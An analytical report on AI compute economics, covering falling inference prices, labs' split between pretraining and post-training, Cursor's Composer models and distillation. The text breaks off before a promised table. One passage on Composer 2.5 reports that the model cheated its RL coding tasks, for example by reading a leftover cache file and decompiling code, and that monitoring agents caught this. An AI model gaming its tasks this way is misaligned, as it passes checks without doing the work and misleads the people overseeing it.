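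Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports a later Epoch AI estimate that prices are falling 13-fold a year. The estimate tracks the price of answering one question from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a model that scores at least 81.25%. Multiple-choice questions are short and easy to train for, so the price of long agent tasks may be falling more slowly. Epoch AI warns that small models trained on the outputs of stronger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, and that models below some size may be unable to act as capable agents however they are trained.

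The price of a fixed capability falls because smaller models come to match older, larger ones, models learn to reason in fewer tokens, software gets more efficient, and new chips do more work per dollar. A newcomer with old hardware gets most of these benefits if other developers publish their models and software. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several benchmarks. So within about a year, a capability that once needed a data centre may need only a desktop computer. The frontier moves on in the meantime, and we can't infer the price of the newest capability from the price of a fixed one.

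The world's stock of inference hardware is also growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 estimates that agentic inference capacity grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while computing power measured in 8-bit operations grew by a factor of 2.6. According to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the estimate compares all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 with those sold up to a year earlier, and has a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. It is based on how many requests each chip could serve at once if every request had 262,000 tokens already in its cache and about 1,000 new ones to process. It therefore depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic speed.

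This is a calculation of what the hardware could do, and when Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. The capacity is also concentrated in the newest chips. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, provides about 73% of the world's inference capacity but only 50% of its raw computing power. A developer that cannot get those chips therefore has a smaller share of inference capacity than its raw computing power would suggest.

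Epoch AI expects capacity to grow more slowly. In its model, moving from the H200 to the GB300 multiplied capacity per chip by eight, and moving from the GB300 to Nvidia's Vera Rubin multiplies it by about 2.2. Demand may absorb the increase anyway. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. A newcomer that plans to compensate for a weaker model by running it longer will have to buy the extra computing time in the same market as companies with stronger models.

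## How frontier developers divide their compute

The companies with the strongest models divide their computing time between training, experiments and serving customers, but they rarely publish the breakdown. Pretraining took 96% of the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining's share now appears far smaller at OpenAI and Anthropic, but nearly every figure is an outside estimate, and the size of the drop depends on what the estimate counts.

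### What the SemiAnalysis shares include

The figures showing the largest shift come from SemiAnalysis and are quoted by Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, in the newsletter ChinaTalk. In early 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 5% of their compute for post-training and 67% for pretraining. SemiAnalysis projects that in late 2026 they will use 55% for post-training and 7% for pretraining. Pretraining's share of the compute for these two stages would fall from 93% to 11%.

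The two shares add up to 72% in early 2024 and 62% in late 2026. Qian doesn't say what the other 28% and 38% are used for, but it is probably serving customers. Dylan Patel (2026), SemiAnalysis's founder, used 40% as a working figure for inference in an August interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. His figure helps to interpret his firm's estimate but can't confirm it.

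Other sources give figures in the same range. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Serving customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which draws on the company's prospectus for its initial public offering. SemiAnalysis's 38% is close to the midpoint of 50% and 27%, though these two figures cover different years and OpenAI is the larger company.

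Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of released models. With R&D at 72% of all compute, those runs would be about 7% of the total. If the rest of SemiAnalysis's split is compute for serving customers, then either its 67% for pretraining includes a lot of research, such as experiments and data preparation, or the two firms' estimates differ by a factor of about nine.

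Other boundaries are unclear too. Mid-training, a stage of further next-token training between pretraining and RL, could be counted with either. Kourabi and Patel describe how OpenAI feeds data from its RL programmes into this stage. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute goes to R&D, but this includes employees' own use of the company's model, Claude. Cloud companies also run both developers' models for their own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic pays for this capacity, whereas OpenAI did not before 2026, so OpenAI's totals leave it out. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that including Microsoft's servers would add about 25% to OpenAI's compute and raise inference from half to 60% of its 2025 total.

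The shares may also measure chip time or money rather than operations, and post-training performs fewer operations per chip-hour. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, trained open models with RL on programming tasks. In one run, 192 chips generated rollouts for 64 chips that updated the weights. The system discarded 60% of the rollouts it started, mostly because they took too long, and the training chips were still idle 30% of the time. In another run, with the chips split equally, the training chips were idle 74% of the time. The tasks were too easy, and every rollout succeeded on 55% of the problems, so those problems gave GRPO no training signal. OpenAI and Anthropic probably waste less, but long rollouts and tasks of the wrong difficulty cause the same problems for any developer.

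If post-training runs at 10% utilisation and pretraining at 25%, both within Epoch AI's assumed ranges, a chip-time split of 55 for post-training to 7 for pretraining gives pretraining 24% of their combined FLOP. At 5% and 35% utilisation, pretraining's share is 47%. The share claim is therefore probably false for these two companies in late 2026 if it refers to chips or spending, but much less clearly false if it refers to FLOP.

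### Most research compute goes into experiments

Denain and Wu's study instead separates the final training runs of released models from all other R&D. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared a year of this spending with the estimated training cost of the models that each company released one quarter later, since a company pays for most of a model's research before its release. They took each model's FLOP from Epoch AI's database, estimated any missing figures themselves, and converted the FLOP to dollars at rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for prices, utilisation and missing FLOP counts to see how much the result could vary. OpenAI's figure comes from Epoch AI's earlier work.

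| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | R&D spending per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

This study counts both pretraining and post-training as part of a final run. The pretraining of OpenAI's released models therefore took less than a tenth of its R&D compute spending in 2024, when post-training still used little compute. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs would account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

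The figures for the Chinese companies are rough. A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training compute, and its cost could be from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but that is too low because the R&D total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's total leaves out the hardware it owns, so its true share is probably below 12.3%.

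Denain and Wu also consider whether followers need fewer experiments than leaders. A company at the frontier has to test many plausible ideas at scale. A follower can read published papers, hear rumours, train on a stronger model's outputs, or learn that something is possible and concentrate on it. It should then be able to put a larger share of its R&D compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not, so Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

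Even MiniMax spent more than four dollars on R&D compute for every dollar it spent on final runs. If a newcomer's RL followed the same pattern, the $1.7 million run from the earlier example would belong to a research programme costing about $7 million to $14 million. That estimate may be too high for a developer that copies a published recipe and never pretrains, because both Chinese companies pretrained their own models. It still suggests that the price of the final run is a poor guide to how much a newcomer has to raise.

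### Reusing an old base and building a new one

OpenAI is the best-known case for post-training. Kourabi and Patel claim that o1, o3 and GPT-5 share the GPT-4o base, and they attribute 18 months of OpenAI's gains to post-training alone. OpenAI has not published details confirming this. If they are right, a base model from the first half of 2024 was good enough to keep OpenAI at or near the frontier through 2025.

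Problems with pretraining may have forced OpenAI into this approach. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that the company had "now fixed" them, and they expected faster progress as a result. The base may also have changed somewhat, since mid-training updates a model's weights with the same next-token method as pretraining. OpenAI also kept buying new material for RL. By Kourabi and Patel's account, it outspent the other leading developers on data and bought hundreds of copies of websites to train ChatGPT Agent. A newcomer with an equally good base would still have to pay for its own mid-training and RL material.

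GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was a much larger model than GPT-4o. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5, released six months later, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. One possible reason is that RL compute, given by 8NT, grows with the size of the base model. A base with five times as many active parameters takes five times as much compute for every RL token and every token served to a customer. While RL was still cheap and improving models quickly, OpenAI could get more improvement for the same spending by running more RL on a smaller base.

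Reusing a base also helps to explain why SemiAnalysis's shares differ so much from the chess results. In the chess experiments, the best share for RL was never more than about a third of the compute for pretraining and RL combined, whereas SemiAnalysis's projection implies 89%. Those experiments compared all of the pretraining compute with a single RL run. A company that builds three generations of models on one base pretrains once and post-trains three times, and its post-training total also includes failed runs and experiments.

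By contrast, Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google's post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro took less than 5% of the model's pretraining compute at launch. Google increased post-training for Gemini 3, but they think it remained small compared with that of other leading developers. They also say Anthropic, xAI and especially Google made significant gains by scaling up pretraining. SemiAnalysis's shares for OpenAI and Anthropic therefore shouldn't be applied to the whole industry, and for Google the share claim was probably still true when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. In May 2026, Epoch AI thought Google looked behind OpenAI and Anthropic in agentic coding, a skill that RL tasks train directly, but many other differences between the companies could explain that.

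Very little is reliably known about the pretraining of the leading 2026 models. Epoch AI says it has limited data on the training compute of closed frontier models after early 2025. A LessWrong post, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, offers guesses about two Anthropic models: Opus 4.8 has 650 billion active parameters and uses the same base as Opus 4.0, and the newer Mythos 5 has 1.3 trillion active parameters. Most open models have about 50 billion.

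The post tests these guesses by estimating what the models would cost to run and comparing the result with Anthropic's prices. The implied profit margins are 83% to 89%, which fit SemiAnalysis's claims about the company. The test is weak, though, because a smaller model with a higher margin, or a larger one on cheaper hardware, could sell at the same price. If the guesses are about right, Anthropic has reused an old base and also built a new one twice the size, and its best base has about 26 times as many active parameters as a typical open one.

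### A smaller share of a larger total

In the SemiAnalysis estimate, pretraining's share of compute falls from 67% to 7%, a factor of 9.6. The absolute amount of pretraining compute still grows if total compute grows by more than that factor, which it almost certainly has. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity rose about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 1.7 million. Forecasts for 2026 suggest another fourfold increase at OpenAI and Anthropic.

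The table applies this growth, 68-fold in all, to the SemiAnalysis shares, with total compute in early 2024 set at 100. This assumes that OpenAI's growth through 2025 is typical of both companies.

| Use of compute | Early 2024 | Late 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 67 | 476 | 7-fold |
| Post-training | 5 | 3,740 | 750-fold |
| Everything else | 28 | 2,584 | 92-fold |
| Total | 100 | 6,800 | 68-fold |

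So pretraining could lose almost all of its share of compute while the amount it uses grows sevenfold. Seven per cent of a large company's compute is also a lot for a newcomer. If OpenAI ends 2026 with the equivalent of 7 million H100s, 7% is 490,000 H100s. Running for 100 days at 35% utilisation, they would perform about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly 450 times what DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took. Even if nine-tenths of that went to experiments, the final run could use about 45 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's.

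A low share therefore doesn't make a leading company's pretraining easy to match, and it leaves the ceiling claim untouched.

### Total compute as the scarce input

Every use of compute draws on much the same stock of chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic describes compute in its prospectus as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and acknowledges that customers want more than it can supply. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion serving customers, or almost $7 of revenue per dollar spent serving them. When it uses chips for pretraining, it gives up the RL, experiments or sales those chips could have supported.

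Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Dylan Patel, illustrated the cost with a hypothetical company that has 20 gigawatts of computing capacity. Raising training's share from 60% to 70% would take 2 gigawatts away from customers. If a gigawatt earns $100 billion a year, the company would lose $200 billion in annual revenue. Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to make such choices anyway, because they believe better models will earn more later. He thinks the shift has begun, because Anthropic kept adding capacity in mid-2026 while its revenue stopped accelerating. The prospectus suggests a similar shift over a longer period. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use rose from about half of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 to two-thirds a year later.

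This is a strong reason to think the bottleneck could be total compute rather than pretraining. Under SemiAnalysis's projection, eliminating pretraining compute would free up only 7% of the two companies' compute, while halving post-training compute would free up more than 27%. More chips would help with either stage, and companies are spending heavily to get them. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* adds that the company has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month to use Nvidia chips.

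OpenAI and Anthropic can still take capacity from other users. Epoch AI estimates that they had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied frontier developers together had less than half. If the two companies start with 20% and grow a third faster than the world's supply each year, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. The shortage would affect newcomers earlier, because they rent from the same suppliers. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had already risen by about 30% that year.

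Total compute doesn't strictly determine who has good models. Patel says that most of the leading Chinese developers have at most 100 to 200 megawatts each, while Anthropic will have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026, at least 25 times as much. Yet he judges the Chinese models to be "not that far behind". This may be because followers can skip many of the leaders' experiments, as Denain and Wu suggest. If so, the leaders need much of their extra compute to find out what works.

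## What developers have achieved from open base models

The leading developers' advantage in compute matters less if a follower can download a good base model and put all its effort into later training. Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, has tried this and published a fairly detailed account. The tool's users instruct an agent that reads and edits their code, and at first that agent ran on other companies' models. Cursor released its own coding model, Composer, in late 2025, followed by Composer 1.5, Composer 2 in March 2026 and Composer 2.5 in May.

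### How Cursor built Composer 2

Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor didn't mention this when it launched Composer 2. After users worked it out, Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a hosting firm, under an authorised commercial partnership.

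The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor chose between K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5, an open model from Z.ai. Cursor ignored the candidates' scores as coding agents, because RL can change those abilities so much that early scores poorly predict how the finished model will perform. It instead tested their existing knowledge of software libraries, on which K2.5 scored 83%, GLM-5 79% and DeepSeek-V3.2 69%, while the closed models GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93% and 89%. In a second test, each model had to reproduce a file after a long series of edits, and DeepSeek-V3.2 came closest of the three candidates.

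Cursor also measured how well each candidate predicted its private code. It summed the loss over the whole codebase so that models that split text differently could be compared. DeepSeek-V3.2's total was about 15% lower than K2.5's, but Cursor chose K2.5 because it was strong in general and ran efficiently on the company's systems. Developers may therefore have good reasons not to choose the base model with the lowest loss.

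Cursor then continued the model's pretraining, mostly on code. It used most of this stage's compute on passages of 32,000 tokens, then extended the length to 256,000 and finished with a short round of supervised fine-tuning. To test whether continued pretraining would help RL, Cursor experimented on a smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. It gave copies of the model a small, medium or large amount of continued pretraining, followed by the same fine-tuning and an identical RL run. The copies with lower loss on Cursor's code earned higher rewards after the same number of RL steps.

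Three copies of one model are too few to establish a scaling law, and because training stopped at a fixed number of steps, the experiment doesn't show whether the weaker copies would have caught up. But the result, which comes from practical programming, agrees with the joint scaling law from chess. It also suggests that a newcomer could benefit from lowering a base model's loss in one field, which doesn't require repeating the original pretraining.

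Cursor trained the model with RL in simulated sessions of its own product, with the same tools that customers' agents use. The algorithm resembled GRPO, but Cursor dropped the division by the standard deviation because it can magnify trivial differences in behaviour into large advantages when every rollout in a group is equally correct.

The reward also included a penalty for effort:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

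Here x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns in a rollout, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, an effort of 3 gets a penalty of 2 and an effort of 15 gets a penalty of 6, so five times the effort brings only three times the penalty. Each extra step adds less to the penalty than the one before, so the model learns to finish easy tasks quickly but can still work for a long time on hard ones.

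When a task no longer fits in its context window, Composer 2 summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. The final reward also applies to the summary's tokens, so RL discourages summaries that omit important information. Cursor found that this method led to fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than asking for summaries with a separate prompt.

### Did RL add new abilities?

Composer 2's average and best-of-K scores both rose during the RL run. Best-of-K, the score of the best of several attempts at each task, is similar to pass@k, which fell at large k in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor's summary of the work, interprets the rise in both scores as a sign that the model was learning new solutions. The technical report itself also argues that RL did more than reweight solutions the model could already produce.

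The evidence for this is suggestive, but a higher best-of-K score rules out the pattern that Yue and colleagues found only if K is in the tens or hundreds. If coverage did improve, one reason could be that Cursor never trained on the same problem twice, whereas Yue and colleagues' model went over the same problems repeatedly and may have overfitted. Cursor also gave its model harder problems as training went on, so there was more left to learn. For a developer with a large supply of fresh tasks, the loss of coverage may be a smaller problem than the early experiments suggested.

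### Composer 2 against its base and its rivals

Cursor tested the models on two public benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Multilingual (software bugs in several programming languages), and on CursorBench, a private set of tasks from its engineers' work. The table gives the percentages Cursor measured or compiled, with the developers' own figures in brackets where Cursor lists them. The unbracketed figure for Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench comes from the benchmark's official leaderboard.

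| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| GLM-5 | 42.7 | 66.9 (73.3) | 59.6 (56.2) |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5 | 68.3 | 60.5 (62.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

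Composer 2's improvement over K2.5 depends heavily on the test. It scored 25 points higher on CursorBench and 11 to 14 points higher on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain was almost 9 points using Cursor's score for K2.5 but less than 1 using Moonshot's. The two companies used different harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. K2.5 did much worse in Cursor's harness, which it had not trained with, so part of Composer 2's gain may come from familiarity with Cursor's tools.

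Familiarity probably helped on CursorBench too, because Composer 2 trained on problems chosen to resemble what Cursor's users ask for, in the harness Cursor used for the test. Cursor has a reasonable case that its benchmark is more realistic than the public ones, since the median task requires 181 changed lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the public sets, and the instructions are much shorter. The 25-point gain is good evidence that Cursor built a better model for its own product, but weaker evidence that the model improved as much at programming generally.

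Composer 2 came close to the best closed models. It beat Opus 4.6 on CursorBench but trailed GPT-5.4 on all three tests. Its Terminal-Bench score nearly matched the one OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, so Composer 2 was about three months behind on that benchmark. Z.ai's own post-training had brought a different open model, GLM-5, almost as far on Terminal-Bench. With no training from Cursor, GLM-5 scored only two points below Composer 2.

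Cursor's earlier Composer models show how much a developer can gain from a better open base model. Cursor reported in its announcement of a partnership with SpaceX that it used over 20 times as much RL for Composer 1.5 as for Composer 1. Composer 1.5 scored 6 to 9 points higher, or roughly 5 to 7 points for each tenfold increase in RL. K2.5 then became available for anyone to download. Before Cursor had trained it at all, K2.5 came within a point of Composer 1.5 on both public benchmarks, although it did much worse on CursorBench. A follower's spending on RL can therefore lose value quickly when a better base model comes out, but the follower can reuse its tasks, software and experience on the new model.

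### Composer 2.5 and the gap to the leaders

Composer 2.5 started from the same K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that it used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. For some of these tasks, an agent deletes a feature from a program with a large set of tests, without breaking the rest, and the model has to write the feature again. The original tests check the result. Cursor kept needing harder tasks because the model learned to solve most of the existing ones during training.

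The model also learned to cheat in more sophisticated ways. In one task it found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered a deleted function's signature. In another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a library. Cursor caught such cases with monitoring agents.

Cursor also changed how Composer learns from individual mistakes in long rollouts. A rollout can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one attempt to use a nonexistent tool among hundreds of successful calls barely affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's token probabilities. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint, for that turn only. This gives the model detailed feedback on the mistake in addition to the ordinary reward for the whole task.

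Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench, up from 61.7% for Composer 2, and 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, up from 73.7%. Anthropic's rival model at the time, Claude Opus 4.7, had reported scores of 69.4% and 80.5%, so Cursor had practically caught up with it on both tests. GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower than Composer 2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, at 77.8%, but reached 82.7% on Terminal-Bench, 13.4 points higher. GPT-5.4's self-reported Terminal-Bench score had also been 13.4 points above Composer 2's, so by that measure Cursor did not narrow the gap with OpenAI in two months of rapid improvement.

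An independent comparison also puts Composer 2.5 close to the leaders. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports scores from Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, which combines three software benchmarks. Composer 2.5 scored 63 in Cursor's tool. Opus 4.7 scored 67 and GPT-5.5 scored 65, each in its developer's own tool at a very high reasoning setting. Both scored lower than Composer 2.5 when run in Cursor's tool. The fast version of Composer 2.5 also cost much less, averaging $0.44 per task compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at maximum reasoning.

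All of these tests concern software. Cursor specialised its model in coding and reports no comparable gains in science, law or mathematics. In the spring of 2026, post-training on an open base brought a developer to near parity in one commercially important field, although at least one closed model was still well ahead on one of the main tests. The result is not a general frontier model, but it may be enough for a company whose customers only want to write programs, and perhaps for anyone else who wants a single capability and has good tasks to train it on.

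### Converting Cursor's training into chips

Cursor's own statements suggest that a small team with few chips could not repeat its success. According to The Indian Express, Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, responded to the criticism over K2.5 by saying that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of Composer 2's compute. Cursor says its own additional training and RL accounted for 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, which leaves 15% for the base. Cursor had an interest in stressing its own contribution, and it has not published the number of tokens, chips or FLOP behind these shares.

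These compute shares can be roughly converted to FLOP by assuming that K2.5 trained on 15 to 30 trillion tokens, about the range between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4. With 32 billion active parameters, the 6ND formula gives 2.9 to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining. If that was a quarter of Composer 2's total, Cursor added three times as much, or 0.9 to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. For Composer 2.5, the 85% to 15% split means Cursor added 5.7 times the base model's compute, or 1.6 to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

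An H800 running at its full 16-bit speed performs about 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day. The table shows how many H800-days Cursor's additional FLOP would take at three levels of utilisation.

| Model and assumed size of K2.5's training text | Added FLOP | H800-days at 35% | At 20% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2, 15 trillion tokens | 0.9 × 10^25 | 290,000 | 510,000 | 1.0 million |
| Composer 2, 30 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10^25 | 580,000 | 1.0 million | 2.0 million |
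| Composer 2.5, 15 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10^25 | 550,000 | 960,000 | 1.9 million |
| Composer 2.5, 30 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 million | 1.9 million | 3.8 million |

The lower figures for each model are more plausible. By the 8NT formula, 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP of RL would mean sampling about 34 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as DeepSeek-V3 was pretrained on. That seems too many for a run of a few weeks, even if continued pretraining used much of the compute. Robinson may have meant chip time rather than FLOP, and RL uses far more chip time per operation. If so, and if Moonshot trained K2.5 at 35% utilisation, the 35% column gives the right number of chip-days regardless of Cursor's utilisation.

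Composer 2 took an estimated 290,000 to 2 million H800-days of training, not counting the pretraining of its base. The low end is two and a half times the roughly 116,000 that DeepSeek-V3's entire training took. Cursor had about two months after K2.5 came out in early 2026, and finishing in 60 days would take about 4,800 to 34,000 H800s. At $2 per chip-hour, the compute would cost $14 million to $97 million for Composer 2 and $26 million to $183 million for Composer 2.5. These totals leave out failed runs and experiments.

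Cursor would have needed fewer physical chips, because it did its continued pretraining on Nvidia's newer B300s and used 8-bit and 4-bit number formats, which let each chip do several times as many operations per second. A French news article, *Cursor peut désormais contrôler votre ordinateur* (2026), reports that Cursor used tens of thousands of xAI's chips to train its latest model around the spring of 2026. The article doesn't name the model, but if it was Composer 2.5, the number is roughly in line with the table, where the lowest estimate is about 9,000 H800s for 60 days.

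Much smaller projects can also start from open models. The Cantonese project described earlier used about 2,000 GPU-hours in its successful runs, and the Indian-language model used about 53,000. Both aimed only to improve results in particular languages. Cursor built Composer 2 to compete with the best coding models in the world, which took between 7 million and 48 million GPU-hours, over a hundred times as many as the Indian-language model.

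Besides chips, Cursor needed a virtual machine with a full programming environment for each RL rollout, and it built a platform that could run hundreds of thousands of them per cluster and start more than 500 a second. The technical report lists over 50 contributors. Cursor also had customers, which a newcomer may find harder to get than the chips, infrastructure or staff. It can release a new version of a model several times a day and use real users' reactions as rewards. It raised $2.3 billion in 2025 and reportedly had annual revenue above $2 billion.

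Composer 2's rollouts came from clusters in the United States and Europe that had no direct connection to the cluster that updated the weights. After each training step, Cursor uploaded only the changes to the weights, a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion parameters, and each site used them to rebuild the new version. A developer can therefore rent much of its RL capacity wherever it is available, as DeepSeek's methods had suggested, though Cursor still had to pay for a great deal of it.

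### Why Cursor moved to a model trained from scratch

In April 2026, a month after releasing Composer 2, Cursor announced that it had been "bottlenecked by compute" and would train on the chips of xAI, which SpaceX had acquired. The partnership gave SpaceX an option to buy Cursor. SpaceX completed the $60 billion purchase in August, according to Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*.

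The partnership also led Cursor to start training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Cursor announced this in May and said the model was using ten times more total compute. By the estimates above, Composer 2.5 took 1.9 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in total, including its base model, so the new model would need 1.9 to 3.8 × 10^26. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 cluster, which Cursor describes as equivalent to a million H100s, could do that in about 11 to 22 days at 20% utilisation. In June, The Decoder reported in *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* that the new model was about as large as the Opus and GPT models, would use 10 to 20 times the compute of Cursor's earlier ones, and was due within weeks.

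Grok 4.5 followed on 8 July. Cursor has not explicitly identified it as the model announced in May, but the timing, size and joint training all fit. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) reports that the companies trained it on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor's records of how people and agents work on code. The companies also added scientific tasks, research papers and other office work to make the model good at more than programming.

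It is harder to say how good Grok 4.5 was. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, called it an "Opus-class model", and that the company claimed it beat comparable models on engineering and knowledge work. CursorBench can't reliably show how it compares, because the companies accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code in the training data. Cursor acknowledges that this gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size.

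Composer 2.5 improved considerably on Composer 2 from the same base, K2.5, and Cursor plans to keep releasing models of that size alongside the larger Grok. Its results therefore don't show that it had reached the limit of what K2.5 could support. The stated reason for the partnership was a shortage of compute, and access to a million H100-equivalents makes a larger base more attractive. Cursor also wanted a broader model, which would have been slow to build from K2.5 by adding RL tasks one field at a time. Relying on a Chinese base may also have been awkward for an American company, although Cursor has not given that as a reason.

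Cursor pretrained its own base model once it could afford to, which is still some evidence that the base model limits what post-training can achieve. The Composer 2 technical report had already noted that the model was probably smaller than closed models of similar ability. It also identified room to improve the architecture, which a developer can't easily change in a downloaded model.

Pretraining on one of the world's largest clusters hasn't put SpaceX in front. In November 2026 Musk described Grok 4.8, the next major version, as "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September. Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining and was going through RL. He predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026). Anthropic had announced two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude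 Mythos 5.2, the day before he made the comparison.

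## Learning from the outputs of stronger models

A developer that can't pay for RL on Cursor's scale can improve an open base model more cheaply through distillation. It sends questions to a stronger model (the teacher), collects the answers along with any reasoning the teacher shows, and fine-tunes its own model (the student) to predict that text token by token. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights.

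The student benefits from compute that somebody else paid for. At $15 per million tokens, the price that Mechanize assumed, a developer would pay $120,000 for 800,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on them once takes about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, at six FLOP per parameter per token. At 35% utilisation, that is roughly 1,200 H800-hours, or $2,500. The teacher's owner may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the research and training behind those answers.

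### What a worked answer teaches

By Ord's upper limits, a model can get at most 30,000 bits of information from a worked solution of 10,000 tokens and at most 1 bit from a pass-or-fail reward. Much of the solution is only wording, so the difference in useful information is smaller.

A worked solution also helps with problems that the student would almost never solve alone. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the student has a 50% chance of getting each one right. It will succeed about once in a million attempts, too rarely for RL to help. A single worked solution shows all 20 correct steps. But a student trained on the teacher's solutions gets no feedback on its own mistakes, which RL does provide.

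This helps explain why small models gain so much from distillation. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that early attempts at RL on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model did not meaningfully improve performance on AIME. As their answers got longer, the models started to repeat themselves. Yet a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 55.5% on AIME 2024 after training on R1's outputs.

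### DeepSeek's comparison and the 1,000-example test

DeepSeek fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples produced with R1, with no RL afterwards. For comparison, it also ran RL directly on Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, with GPT-4o for reference.

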